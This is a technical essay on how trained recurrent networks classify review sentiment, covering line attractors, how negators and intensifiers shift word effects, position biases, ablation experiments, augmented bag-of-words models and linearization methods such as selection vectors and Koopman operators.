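Suppose "good" ordinarily adds 1 to the logit, and "not" shifts this by −2, with the shift decaying at τ = 4.3. In "not good", "good" adds −1. In "not a good", the shift has shrunk to about −1.6, so "good" adds −0.6. In "not in any way good", the three intervening words halve the shift to −1, so "good" adds 0. The phrase reads as neutral, although any English speaker would take it as criticism. With ten words in between, "good" adds +0.8, close to its usual +1.

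The reversal therefore ends long before the shift has disappeared, and how long it lasts depends on the shift's initial size as well as τ. A shift of −4 would take about six words to shrink to −1. But it would also make "not good" count −3, so a network can't prolong the reversal this way without exaggerating the negator's effect on the next word.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo conclude from the two time constants that the effects of modifiers last for "tens of tokens". This fits their numbers poorly, since even the slower direction retains only 10% after ten words. Elsewhere they write that the effects last "a few words", which fits much better. They add that this agrees with what linguists and human annotators have found about the scope of negation.

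### Scope follows grammar

A modifier's scope depends on sentence structure, and only indirectly on distance. Taboada and colleagues quote a music review in which "none of them approach being weak and are all stellar". "None" negates "weak", which comes after four other words, but not "stellar", four words further on. If the negation faded with τ = 4.3, it would apply to "weak" at 39% of its strength and to "stellar" at 16%, instead of the correct 100% and 0%.

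Their program therefore searches backwards from a sentiment word for a negator, instead of counting words. One version searches as far as the nearest clause boundary, while a stricter one continues only as long as it meets words from a list, such as articles and forms of "be". The stricter version worked better, although it misses some negations. In "I don't think it is worth mentioning", a search that starts from "worth" stops at "it" and never reaches "don't".

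Annotators also treat each word as either inside or outside a negation's scope. *Scope resolution of predicted negation cues* (2021) gives the example "It had no effect on IL-10 secretion", in which all four words after "no" are inside the scope and the two before it are outside. A fading negation would apply in full to "effect" but at half strength to "secretion". *Negation-Instance Based Evaluation of End-to-End Negation Resolution* (2021) describes another annotation scheme, which includes the subject of the sentence in the scope. The subject usually comes before "not", so a network that reads forwards has already processed it by the time it reaches the negation.

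Still, a simple limit on the number of words works quite well in practice. *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues, 2001) describes a program that searches hospital records for conditions that a patient does not have. It allows at most five words between the negator and the medical term. About 84% of the terms it marked as absent were absent, compared with 68% for an older program that negated everything up to the end of the sentence. The older program also recognised fewer negating phrases, so the shorter window does not explain all of the improvement.

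Such a window wrongly negates a finding in one of their own examples, "no infiltrates and EKG revealed sinus tachycardia". The patient does have sinus tachycardia, a fast heartbeat, but only four words separate it from "no", so a five-word window includes it.

Strohm and Klinger (2018), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Role of Amplifiers, Downtoners, and Negations*, used tweets to compare a word window with a rule based on automatic analysis of each sentence's grammar. The window, which stopped early at punctuation and at conjunctions such as "but", worked best at two words. For negators it reached an F1 score of 0.91, against 0.86 for the rule. Most of the rule's mistakes came from errors in the grammatical analysis, because tweets often lack punctuation. Strohm and Klinger had expected a longer window, since an earlier study of Twitter had arrived at 3.8 words. They suspect that theirs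 was shorter because they looked only at emotion words and not at the full scope.

The GRU's time constants are close to these windows, so the network has probably learned how far a negator usually is from the word it affects. Learning this distance is less than learning the negator's scope. According to *Using Structured Representation and Data* (2019), punctuation alone is a strong predictor of scope in most annotated collections. To test whether the GRU uses punctuation, one could feed it "not" followed by either a comma or a neutral word, and compare how far the state is from the line afterwards. If the state returns sooner after the comma, the network has learned something about clauses.

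### How the toy network times its modifiers

In the toy language, "not" reverses the next four words and leaves the fifth unchanged. A mode that only decays can't reproduce this sharp cutoff. With an eigenvalue of 0.8, for example, 51% of the deflection remains for the fourth word and 41% for the fifth.

A pair of modes that rotates as it decays can do better. Suppose that at each word the deflection shrinks by the same factor of 0.8 but also turns by 22.5 degrees. Its component in the original direction is then 20% at the fourth word and exactly 0 at the fifth. This is only a partial solution, because the component weakens over the first four words and becomes slightly negative after the fifth. But it may explain why the GRU trained on the toy language used a rotating pair for "not" and a single, very fast mode for "extremely".

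Deleting these modes eliminated the effects of both modifiers on "bad". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo chose which modes to delete by removing one mode's component at a time from the state right after the modifier and ranking the modes by how much the output changed. They then deleted the modes cumulatively, starting with the highest-ranked.

Because they ranked the modes by their effect, the top one was bound to matter. The informative result is that so few deletions removed the whole modification. However, they report the test for only one valence word. The Yelp network's time constants are also less directly related to modes, because the researchers measured them along principal components, and the return along one component can combine several modes.

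### Opening words

The network has a hidden state before it processes the first word, and training adjusts this initial state along with the weights. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo were surprised to find it far from the line attractor, rather than in the neutral part of the line, with a large component in both directions of the modifier subspace. The barcode they computed for this state resembled that of "extremely". The network therefore starts every review as if it had just processed an intensifier, and gives extra weight to the opening words.

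With a time constant of 4.3 tokens, this emphasis would fall to a tenth of its initial strength after ten words, so it affects little more than the first sentence. The researchers presume that the network learned this emphasis because it improves classification. That would make sense if many reviewers begin with their verdict ("Great place!").

To test this, they removed the initial state's component in the modifier subspace and changed nothing else. The network then classified 68 fewer test reviews correctly (a drop of 0.17 percentage points) and 1,150 fewer training reviews (0.23 points). Removing the component in a random plane had no effect on accuracy, so disturbing the initial state doesn't by itself explain the loss.

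### Closing words

Words at the end of a review also have more effect, but for a different reason. When the network reads a word like "awesome", the logit jumps and then falls over about 50 tokens to a lower, lasting level. If the review ends before the logit reaches that level, the final logit still includes part of the word's temporary effect.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo traced the temporary effect to two modes with time constants of about 7 and 20 tokens. Valence words activate both modes strongly, and both overlap with the readout. If $k$ tokens follow a word before the review ends, its contribution to the logit is approximately

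$$v(k) = \beta + a_1 e^{-k/7} + a_2 e^{-k/20}$$

Here $\beta$ is the lasting contribution, which the line attractor stores, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the temporary contributions of the two modes. With invented values of $\beta = 1$ and $a_1 = a_2 = 0.5$, a word contributes 2 at the end of the review, about 1.5 if it comes seven tokens earlier, 1.2 if twenty and 1.04 if fifty. When the researchers removed the two modes, the temporary effect shrank or disappeared.

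They group the emphasis on closing words with the other contextual effects, but it doesn't require the mechanism behind "not bad". A purely linear network could produce it in the same way, because the formula depends only on how many tokens follow a word, not on which ones. The emphasis on opening words does require a nonlinear update, because it relies on a change in the input Jacobian.

To remove the effect, the researchers added 50 blank tokens to the end of every review, which gave the temporary contributions time to decay. The network then classified 20 fewer test reviews correctly, a loss of 0.05 points. It also classified 1,000 fewer training reviews correctly, a loss of 0.2 points, which is four times as large. Most of the benefit of emphasising closing words therefore doesn't carry over to new text, while the benefit of the initial state carries over much better.

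### How much the position effects matter

The GRU classified 95.84% of the test reviews correctly. The reported losses imply about 40,000 test reviews, so it made roughly 1,660 errors. Removing the emphasis on opening words increases the number of errors by about 4%, and removing the emphasis on closing words increases it by about 1%.

A loss of 20 reviews could also be chance. It is a net figure, since a perturbation corrects some errors as well as causing new ones. A net loss of 20 would be hard to explain by chance if fewer than about 100 answers changed in total, but unremarkable if several hundred did. For the net loss of 68, the corresponding limit is about 1,200 changes. The paper doesn't give the totals. The losses on the training reviews are far too large to be chance, so both effects are real properties of this network, but the evidence that closing emphasis helps on new reviews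 is weak.

A simpler model provides another estimate of how much position affects accuracy. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added terms for modifiers to a bag-of-words model, and then terms for the beginning and end of the review. The position terms raised its accuracy on Yelp from 95.40% to 95.63%. This gain of 0.23 points is close to the 0.22 points that the GRU lost from the two perturbations together. On the IMDB film reviews, the same terms added only 0.07 points.

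Variation between training runs can easily hide differences of this size, so a network with neither position effect could turn out as accurate as one with both. *Why and when should you pool?* (Maini, Kolluru and colleagues, 2020) trained each classifier five times from different random starting weights. With 10,000 training reviews, the accuracy of one standard design had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on Yelp and 0.8 on IMDb.

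In other cases, position can matter a great deal. Maini and colleagues trained a bidirectional LSTM that reads the text forwards and backwards and combines the two final states. They used Yelp reviews with unrelated Wikipedia sentences added on both sides, so that two thirds of each text was irrelevant. The network's accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing, compared with 93% on the plain reviews. With the irrelevant text on one side only, it still reached 93%. A version that pooled the hidden states from the whole text, instead of using only the final ones, also reached 93% with the review in the middle.

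Words at both ends of a text had the most influence on the bidirectional networks. This supports the finding about closing words, but not the one about opening words. Each direction favours the words it has read most recently, and the backward direction reads the beginning of the text last. The bidirectional networks would therefore favour opening words even without a learned initial state that acts like "extremely".

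Maini and colleagues attribute the bias to training. Early in training, the error signal that adjusts the weights becomes extremely weak by the time it reaches the middle of a long text, so the network learns from the ends first. It can then fit its training examples before it has learned to use the middle. The signal recovers as the network trains on more examples. Their networks had at most 25,000, while the GRU had about 500,000. This may be why the GRU could carry evidence through a whole review and had only a mild preference for the review's beginning and end.

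## Tests by intervention and by simpler models

The evidence so far shows mainly that the GRU has a line attractor and that modifiers push its state off the line into a small subspace. But a network can contain a structure without relying on it, or rely on a structure that explains only a little of its accuracy. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo tested whether these structures are necessary by damaging the trained GRU, and whether they are sufficient to explain its accuracy by building a much simpler classifier with the same kind of modifiers.

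### Shuffled reviews

They first measured how much the network relies on word order. They shuffled the words in every Yelp test review and tested the GRU, which had been trained on unshuffled reviews. Its accuracy fell by about 4 points from 95.84%, whereas a bag-of-words model's accuracy would not change.

Shuffling lowers the GRU's accuracy by more than its whole advantage over the bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. The bag-of-words model scores 93.57%, only 2.27 points below the GRU on unshuffled text, a difference of about 900 of the 40,000 test reviews. The GRU does worse than this model on shuffled text, probably because "not" still pushes the state off the line but the next word is now arbitrary. If the "not" from "not bad" lands in front of "delicious", the network treats praise as a complaint. Shuffling therefore adds misleading context as well as removing useful context,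 so 2.27 points is the better estimate of how much context improves accuracy on Yelp.

### Removing the modifier subspace

Another intervention leaves the text alone and disables one part of the network. After every word, the researchers deleted the part of the hidden state that lay in the modifier subspace. If the columns of a matrix $M$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace, the operation is

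$$h_t \leftarrow h_t - M M^\top h_t$$

They removed three directions here, one more than the two that span the plane holding most of the modifiers. The three short reviews with "awesome", "extremely awesome" and "not awesome" then had nearly the same logits. "Awesome" and "like" still raised the logit as before, but "not" and "extremely" no longer made a difference. Over the whole test set, the removal lowered accuracy about as much as shuffling did. Removing three random directions had a negligible effect.

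The random directions are a weak control, however. In a state of 200 units, three of them contain on average only 1.5% of the variance, so deleting them barely disturbs the network. A stricter control would delete three other directions along which the state varies as much as it does in the modifier subspace. The example reviews partly reduce this concern, because praise still accumulated after the modifier subspace was deleted, and general damage would probably have disturbed that too.

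The removal also lowers performance by more than the 2.27 points that separate the GRU from the bag-of-words model. This is probably because the GRU learned its ordinary word weights together with its modifiers. The bag-of-words model may learn to treat "not" itself as a sign of a complaint, while this is less necessary for the GRU. With its modifiers disabled, the GRU is then worse at using word counts than a model trained only on them. Misplaced modifiers can't explain the extra loss, since modifiers no longer have an effect.

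Two equal losses could still come from different reviews. To check this, one could shuffle the reviews and remove the subspace together. If the subspace contains nearly all of the network's sensitivity to word order, shuffling should then add almost no further loss. The paper reports each intervention only separately.

### A bag-of-words model with modifiers

To test sufficiency, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo turned the bilinear model into a classifier of its own. It adds up word weights like a bag-of-words model, but each word has a second weight, $\beta_{mod}$, that counts only after a modifier:

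$$\text{logit} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\beta[t] + s[t]\,\beta_{mod}[t]\right) + b$$

$$s[t] = \sum_{m}\sum_{t'} \alpha_m\, e^{-(t-t')/\tau_m}$$

The inner sum runs over the positions $t'$, up to position $t$, at which modifier $m$ occurs. Before the first modifier, $s$ is 0. Each modifier then adds an effect with a learned strength $\alpha_m$, which decays with a learned time constant $\tau_m$. The researchers used 400 modifiers.

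In the simplest version, $\beta_{mod}$ equals $\beta$, so a modifier multiplies the ordinary weights of the words after it. In the richer version, the model learns the modifier weights separately, so "not" can shift "good" and "great" by unrelated amounts. Further terms treat the beginning and end of the review as modifiers, with the end modifying the words before it.

The researchers trained these models on the reviews without copying any weights from the GRU. The table lists test accuracies for these models and the recurrent networks.

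| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% | 89.47% |
| With position terms that scale the word weights | 93.99% | 89.57% |
| With position terms that have their own weights | 94.37% | 89.60% |
| With modifiers that scale the word weights | 94.76% | 89.90% |
| With modifiers that have their own weights | 95.40% | 90.68% |
| With modifiers and position terms that have their own weights | 95.63% | 90.75% |
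| Vanilla RNN | 92.96% | 89.55% |
| UGRNN | 95.67% | 89.43% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 91.59% |

On Yelp, the best augmented model recovers most of the GRU's advantage over the bag-of-words model:

$$\frac{95.63 - 93.57}{95.84 - 93.57} = \frac{2.06}{2.27} \approx 91\%$$

The full modifier model also beats the LSTM. At least half of its gain over the bag-of-words model comes from its form rather than its size. It has about 541,000 parameters, compared with 90,001 for the bag-of-words model, but a version in which modifiers only scale the word weights adds just 800 parameters and recovers 52% of the gain.

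Giving the modifiers their own weights adds another 0.64 points. This gain supports describing negation as a word-specific shift, although the model also has 270,000 more weights to fit.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo used three sets of modifier weights to match the bilinear model with three terms. But in their printed formula, each modifier has a single strength and time constant for all three sets, so the sets always contribute in the same proportions and add up to one set, as in the formula above. Either the printed formula is missing an index, or one set of modifier weights was enough to reach 95.40%.

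The augmented models ignore clause boundaries, and in them two negators reinforce each other instead of cancelling. Since such a model comes within 0.21 points of the GRU's accuracy on Yelp, or about 84 test reviews, that accuracy is very little evidence of whether the GRU handles clauses or double negation correctly. The two models could also have similar accuracy but classify different reviews correctly. The paper doesn't report how often their predictions match, which would have been a stronger test of whether the GRU works in the same way.

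### Weaker results on film reviews

The 91% figure does not hold on IMDB. The best augmented model beats the GRU there by more than a point, because the GRU scores only 0.16 points above the bag-of-words model. On the usual IMDB test set of 25,000 reviews, 0.16 points is 40 reviews, which could easily be chance. The LSTM is the only recurrent network with a clear advantage over the bag-of-words model, and the best augmented model recovers about 60% of that advantage (1.28 of 2.12 points).

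The LSTM may use context in a way that the augmented model doesn't, or it may simply have learned better word weights. The published analysis of modifiers covers only networks trained on Yelp, so it doesn't help decide between these explanations. The augmented model does show that context is useful on IMDB and that a simple classifier can learn to use it, although the GRU gained almost nothing from training on the same reviews.

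Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) report IMDB accuracies between 86.86% and 87.96% for the four architectures, all below the 88.53% of their bag-of-words model. Yet these networks had line attractors, so a network can evidently accumulate evidence along a line without measurably benefiting from context. The IMDB networks may still have used context, since a network could handle "not" correctly and score lower because of poor word weights. A shuffling test would have settled whether they did.

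The LSTM's accuracy on IMDB rose from 86.93% in the 2019 paper to 91.59% in the 2020 paper. This 4.66-point gain is larger than any difference between models in the table. Comparisons between architectures on IMDB may therefore reflect how well the researchers trained each network more than what it can compute.

### Gated networks and the vanilla RNN

On Yelp, the architectures differ more clearly. Shuffling reduced the accuracy of the GRU, LSTM and UGRNN by similar amounts but did not affect the vanilla RNN's. The vanilla RNN also differs from the other three in scoring below the bag-of-words model, hardly changing its response to "awesome" after "not", and lacking a clear modifier subspace. One would expect these differences if the subspace is what allows a network to use context. However, the comparison covers only four networks, and only one of them lacks a clear subspace.

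That one network may also be unusual because it is probably the vanilla RNN with the unstable oscillation. Each of the four recurrent networks has the same Yelp accuracy, to two decimal places, in the 2019 and 2020 papers, so the two papers probably analyse the same trained networks. If they do, the oscillation could be why this vanilla RNN fails with modifiers, in which case the failure would be weak evidence about vanilla RNNs in general. This would fit Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's suspicion that the problem lies in training. To test this, one could train many vanilla RNNs, keep those that settle, and look for a modifier subspace in them.

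The researchers repeated much of the analysis on the LSTM, but they report the removal experiment only for the GRU. The claim that a network needs its modifier subspace therefore rests on one trained GRU, which they chose because it performed best.

### Would other networks learn the same mechanism?

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suggest that the similarity between the GRU and the LSTM points to a universal mechanism. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, by the same five researchers as the 2019 sentiment paper, had examined this idea on a much larger scale. They combined four architectures with different activation functions, sizes and penalties on the weights, and trained each combination from 30 random starting points, giving 2,880 networks for each of three tasks: storing three bits, producing sine waves, and adding up one of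 two noisy signals while ignoring the other.

They compared the networks in two ways. The first measured whether a linear transformation could align the hidden states of two networks on the same inputs. By this measure, networks clustered by architecture and activation function, and a trained network could even be more similar to an untrained one than to another trained network with a different activation function. The second, used for the three-bit task, reduced each network to a graph, with the fixed points as nodes and the probabilities of moving from one to another as links. The researchers estimated these probabilities by starting the network 100 times near each fixed point. The graphs were very similar for all architectures.

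Before this comparison, they discarded the networks whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number. These were fewer than 10% of the networks, but they were the most likely to have learned a different solution. On the task of adding up a signal, all architectures had an approximate line attractor, but they maintained it differently. The vanilla RNNs used one mode with an eigenvalue near 1, while the gated networks spread the total over many such modes.

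Other work has found larger differences. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found qualitatively different solutions in networks trained with identical settings. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* likewise found several internal structures for one task. Some features recurred in most training runs while others varied, so the paper recommends checking any proposed mechanism over many runs.

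Whether networks find the same solution seems to depend partly on the task. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 vanilla RNNs on four non-language tasks. They fitted a linear rule to how each network's state changes over time, then compared pairs of networks by rotating one rule to match the other as closely as possible and measuring the remaining difference. Harder tasks made the dynamics more similar, presumably because fewer solutions work, but made the weights more different. Networks were also more alike when they were larger or trained with penalties that favoured sparse or low-rank weights.

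If this extends to text, the line attractor should be more consistent between networks than the handling of modifiers. A Yelp classifier can't do well without accumulating evidence, but context adds only 2.27 points, so training constrains how a network processes "not" much less. The toy language gave the network a target after every word, which constrains the solution more than one label per review. In a related result, Huang and colleagues found that networks became more similar and developed additional line attractors when they had to output the size of a difference as well as its sign.

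They also found that similar dynamics don't guarantee similar behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. When they changed the training settings so that networks adapted their internal features more strongly to the task, the networks' dynamics became more alike, but their performance on longer sequences varied more. Similarly, two sentiment classifiers could agree on ordinary reviews but disagree on rare constructions such as double negation.

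### Is the line a product of the task or of training?

Agreement between networks can also come from the training method they share. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, study a linear network that receives a brief pulse and has to reproduce its size after a fixed delay. Only the output at that moment matters, so many solutions work. Ordinary training from small initial weights leads to a single persistent mode, much like a line attractor. Minimising total activity instead leads to a different kind of solution. The best solutions by that measure pass the signal through a chain of different directions and amplify it along the way, so that it reaches the readout at the right time. The persistent mode in this task therefore reflects a bias towards small weights rather than a requirement of the task.

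The argument applies less strongly to reviews, because they vary in length. The readout has to recover a word's contribution whether 10 or 200 words follow it, and a chain timed for one delay can't do that. A persistent total is therefore a natural solution to sentiment classification under any training method. Modifiers, however, act for only a few words, so a network could handle them with many kinds of temporary activity.

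Qian and Pehlevan also found that in networks with low activity, the directions with the most variance were not the ones with the most influence on the output. The modifier subspace, which was not visible in the first plots of the state space, is a similar case.

Researchers can also train networks to avoid the usual solution. The method in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) penalises a network if its activity can be predicted linearly from that of networks trained earlier. On standard neuroscience tasks, the resulting networks stored information in directions that changed over time, without fixed-point attractors or slow surfaces. Some performed better than ordinary networks under difficult conditions that were absent from training. Nobody seems to have applied the method to sentiment classifiers, where it could show whether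 a network can use context without a line attractor and a modifier subspace.

### Replication

No preprint appears to have independently replicated the modifier result. Aitken and colleagues' study of topic classifiers supports the finding that networks accumulate evidence on simple attractors, but Maheswaranathan and Sussillo co-wrote it. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues, a separate group, used the same fixed-point method but didn't examine modifiers.

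A replication would take little compute by current standards because the networks are small, and the Yelp reviews are public. It would require training perhaps 30 GRUs from different starting weights and reporting how many develop a modifier subspace, how many dimensions it has, and how much accuracy each network loses without it. The removal experiment should also include a control subspace with as much variance as the modifier subspace.

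## Other linear descriptions of context: selection vectors, switching systems and Koopman operators

The barcode of "not" measures how the modifier changes a word's immediate effect on the logit. A separate quantity, $\ell_1^\top J_{inp}\,x$, measures how much of the word's effect on the state enters the slowest mode and is therefore kept. Context can change this quantity by changing $J_{inp}$, so that the same word moves the state in a different direction, or by changing $\ell_1$, so that the network keeps a different part of the same movement. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo explain modifiers by changes in $J_{inp}$. Neuroscientists studying decisions had earlier proposed changes in $\ell_1$, which they call the selection vector because it determines which inputs a network accumulates.

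### Integrating one of two inputs on cue

Mante, Sussillo, Shenoy and Newsome (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, studied monkeys that judged either the motion or the colour of a visual display. A cue indicated which feature to judge, so the same display could require opposite answers. Information about the irrelevant feature still reached the frontal cortex, which raised the question of what kept it from affecting the decision.

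The researchers trained recurrent networks on the same task and linearized them. Each cue produced its own line attractor, along which the network added up the relevant evidence. The selection vector overlapped strongly with the relevant input and was nearly perpendicular to the irrelevant one. An irrelevant input pushed the state off the line, but it returned to about the same place on it.

Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, give a formula that separates the two ways in which context can act. Write $i = J_{inp}\,x$ for the push of an input, and $\ell$ for the selection vector. Between contexts A and B, the input's lasting effect differs by

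$$\ell_A^\top i_A - \ell_B^\top i_B = \bar{\ell}^{\,\top}(i_A - i_B) + (\ell_A - \ell_B)^\top\,\bar{i}$$

where the bars denote averages over the two contexts. The formula is exact, because the mixed products $\ell_A^\top i_B$ and $\ell_B^\top i_A$ cancel when one multiplies out the right side. Pagan and colleagues call the term with $i_A - i_B$ input modulation and the term with $\ell_A - \ell_B$ selection vector modulation.

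They also divide input modulation into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is a change in how strongly the input pushes the state along the line attractor, which affects the running total at once. The indirect part is a change in the input at right angles to the line, which affects the total only as the state settles. This division assumes that the line points in the same direction in both contexts, which was approximately true in their recordings from rats.

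### A numerical case of each route

The two-dimensional system from the discussion of fixed points can illustrate all three routes. Its recurrent matrix has rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), its line attractor points along (1, 0), and its selection vector is (1, 1). Changing the 0.5 in the top row to −0.5 changes the selection vector to (1, −1) but doesn't move the line attractor. Suppose the readout is (1, 0) and "good" should add 1 to the logit in plain text and subtract 1 after "not". The last four columns give the difference between these two effects.

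| Route | Push of "good": plain / after "not" | Selection vector: plain / after "not" | Gap at once | One step later | Two steps later | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct input modulation | (1, 0) / (−1, 0) | (1, 1) / (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Indirect input modulation | (0, 1) / (0, −1) | (1, 1) / (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Selection vector modulation | (0, 1) / (0, 1) | (1, 1) / (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

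All three networks end up with the same answer. In the bottom two rows, however, "not" has no effect on the logit at the moment the network reads "good". A barcode would be 0 for these networks, although they completely reverse the lasting effect of "good".

The bottom two rows also have the same time course, so the logit alone can't distinguish them. Pagan and colleagues face this problem with their rats, because they can't observe the selection vector in a brain. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted linear models to recordings from monkeys and found that two worked equally well, one in which the recurrent dynamics changed with context and one in which the inputs changed slightly. In a trained network, however, researchers can calculate both terms from the weights.

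### What trained networks do, and what they could do

Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 vanilla networks of 100 units on a version of the task in which evidence arrives as brief pulses. Most relied mainly on selection vector modulation, as Mante and colleagues' networks had. But Pagan and colleagues could also construct networks that performed the task with any mixture of the three routes. The average activity of these networks looked much like the animals' recordings, so such a resemblance is weak evidence for selection vector modulation.

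The seven recorded rats differed in how quickly context affected the running total, and these differences matched their behaviour. If context acts slowly, pulses just before the decision have less time than early ones to be treated differently in the two contexts. The theory predicts a negative correlation between the neural and behavioural measures of this timing, and the measured value was −0.73. Animals that perform a task equally well can therefore use different mechanisms, and ordinary network training may produce only some of the possible ones.

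The rank of the recurrent weight matrix also limits how context can change a network's computation. Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, studied networks whose recurrent matrix has rank one, so it is the product of a column $m$ and a row $n^\top$. Near a fixed point, the recurrent Jacobian of such a network is $D\,m\,n^\top$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ contains each unit's responsiveness. Context can change $D$, but every row of the product is a multiple of $n^\top$, so the selection vector always points along $n$. These networks solved the task through input modulation alone. Zhang and colleagues then built a rank-three network by hand that used only selection vector modulation.

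### The choice of state variable

Even in a network whose weights are known, the split between the two terms depends on which numbers one calls the state. For a vanilla RNN, the input Jacobian is $D\,W^x$, which varies with the state because $D$ does. One could instead follow the summed inputs $z_t$ before they pass through the tanh:

$$z_t = W^h \tanh(z_{t-1}) + W^x x_t + b$$

The input Jacobian is now $W^x$ in every context, so input modulation is impossible by definition. The product $\ell^\top J_{inp}\,x$ stays the same because the factor $D$ is now part of the selection vector, which is $\ell$ for $h$ and $D\,\ell$ for $z$.

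According to Pagan and colleagues, Mante and colleagues could only have found selection vector modulation because they linearized their networks in the variable $z$. Pagan and colleagues linearized their own 1,000 networks in $h$, which makes their similar result more informative.

The sentiment studies also use $h$, so they can detect changes in the input Jacobian. The result depends less on the choice of variable in gated networks, because a word also enters the gates, where the old state multiplies its effect. No equally simple change of variable makes the input Jacobian constant in these networks.

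### Where "not" fits in

The cue in the integration task stays on for the whole trial, so each context has its own fixed points and its own selection vector. The word "not" is present for a single step, and the state then moves back toward the line. There is therefore no fixed point at which to define a selection vector for "after 'not'".

One can still follow a word's push along the way back. Let $\tilde h_1, \tilde h_2, \dots, \tilde h_k$ be the states the network would pass through after the modifier if it received only blank inputs, with $\tilde h_k$ close to the line. To first order, the lasting effect of a word $x$ that comes right after the modifier is

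$$\ell_1^\top\, J_{rec}(\tilde h_{k-1}) \cdots J_{rec}(\tilde h_2)\,J_{rec}(\tilde h_1)\; J_{inp}\big|_{(h^{mod},\,0)}\,x$$

Everything to the left of $J_{inp}$ acts as the selection vector after "not". If the recurrent Jacobians differ from those on the line while the state is returning to it, "not" also changes which part of the input's effect on the state lasts. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's barcodes use only $J_{inp}$ and the readout, and the main text of their paper reports no test of whether selection changes.

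Their results do show that much of the modification is direct, since the immediate linear estimate accounted for most of the effect. The training targets favoured a change that affects the readout at once. In the toy language, the network had to output the correct total immediately after every word, so a network that used only one of the slow routes would have given the wrong total right after "not good" and corrected it later.

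The Yelp network was less constrained, because training used only the logit at the end of the review. Its barcodes show that "not" also has an immediate effect there, but a slow contribution could add to this effect or partly cancel it. One could measure the slow contribution by taking the gap between the logits for "not good" and "good", first right after the phrase and again after 50 blank inputs. Dividing each gap by the ordinary effect of "good" at the same delay would remove fading unrelated to "not". If the ratio changed, the immediate barcode would be missing part of the mechanism.

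### Learning where to linearize

Linearizing a network after training leaves open which fixed point to use at each moment, and the errors build up over a text. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, make both problems part of training. They train an ordinary recurrent network together with a linear approximation that has its own state, $a_t$. A second network $E$, called the expansion network, looks at the approximation's previous state and chooses the point around which to linearize next:

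$$e_t = E(a_{t-1})$$

$$a_t = e_t + J_{rec}\big|_{(e_t,\,0)}\,(a_{t-1} - e_t) + J_{inp}\big|_{(e_t,\,0)}\,x_t$$

Both Jacobians are computed from the recurrent network's weights, so the approximation has no additional matrices to learn. A conventional switching linear system jumps between a fixed set of matrices, whereas here the expansion point can move continuously, which suits a line attractor better. Researchers also don't have to choose the number of linear systems in advance.

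The training loss has four parts. Two of them penalise errors on the task, one for the recurrent network and one for the approximation. The other two are

$$R_e = \sum_t \lVert e_t - F(e_t, 0)\rVert^2 \qquad\qquad R_a = \sum_t \lVert a_t - h_t\rVert^2$$

$R_e$ pushes the expansion points toward fixed points of the recurrent network, and $R_a$ keeps the two trajectories close together. Smith and colleagues generally give $R_e$ the largest weight, because the method is useful only if the expansion points are close to fixed points.

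They tested it on integrating one of two noisy inputs, using a vanilla RNN with 128 units and trials of 25 steps. In each context, the approximation accumulated the relevant input in a single mode with an eigenvalue of 1. The selection vector again overlapped with the relevant input and was almost perpendicular to the irrelevant one. Ordinary training produced basically the same solution, so the extra penalties did not create it.

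The jointly trained approximation was also more accurate than linearization after training, even though the comparison favoured linearization. Linearization received the network's true state before every step and had to predict only the next one, because its errors would otherwise have accumulated. The jointly trained approximation ran through each trial without being reset to the network's true state.

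On a task that required storing three bits, however, joint training changed the mechanism. An ordinary GRU had stable points for the eight memories, with saddles between them. The jointly trained GRU instead had eight marginally stable points, even when Smith and colleagues started from the weights of an ordinary trained GRU. An explanation of the jointly trained network may therefore not apply to the network that ordinary training would have produced.

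The only other test used recordings of 202 neurons in a monkey making reaching movements. None of the three tests involved language, and the average Yelp review is seven times as long as a trial in the integration task.

Modifiers would be harder to handle than the cue in that task. Smith and colleagues could include the cue as a constant input when they looked for expansion points, so each context had its own line. In the sentiment GRU, the state after "not" is several steps away from the line, and $J_{inp}$ is different there. If the expansion network gave a nearby point on the line, the approximation would use the ordinary $J_{inp}$, and "good" would still count as positive. A point off the line could make the approximation correct for "not good", but $R_e$ would penalise it because it would not be close to a fixed point.

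Joint training might resolve the conflict by producing a network with slow points off the line, where the state could stay after "not". Such a network would process negation differently from the GRU that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo analysed. Smith and colleagues suggest using their method to look for the limits of fixed-point analysis, because they expect the method to fail only where switching between linearizations around fixed points describes a network badly. Negation in text would be a good test case.

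### One matrix for a whole network

A different approach avoids choosing expansion points altogether. In 1931 the mathematician Bernard Koopman showed that a nonlinear system can be described linearly if one follows functions of its state instead of the state itself. Take a state with two numbers, $u$ and $v$, that become $0.9u$ and $0.5v + u^2$ at each step. The square makes this rule nonlinear. But if one also tracks $z = u^2$ as a third number, the rule becomes

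$$u \to 0.9u \qquad v \to 0.5v + z \qquad z \to 0.81z$$

which is linear in $u$, $v$ and $z$. Most systems need infinitely many such functions, so in practice researchers fit a finite matrix and accept an error.

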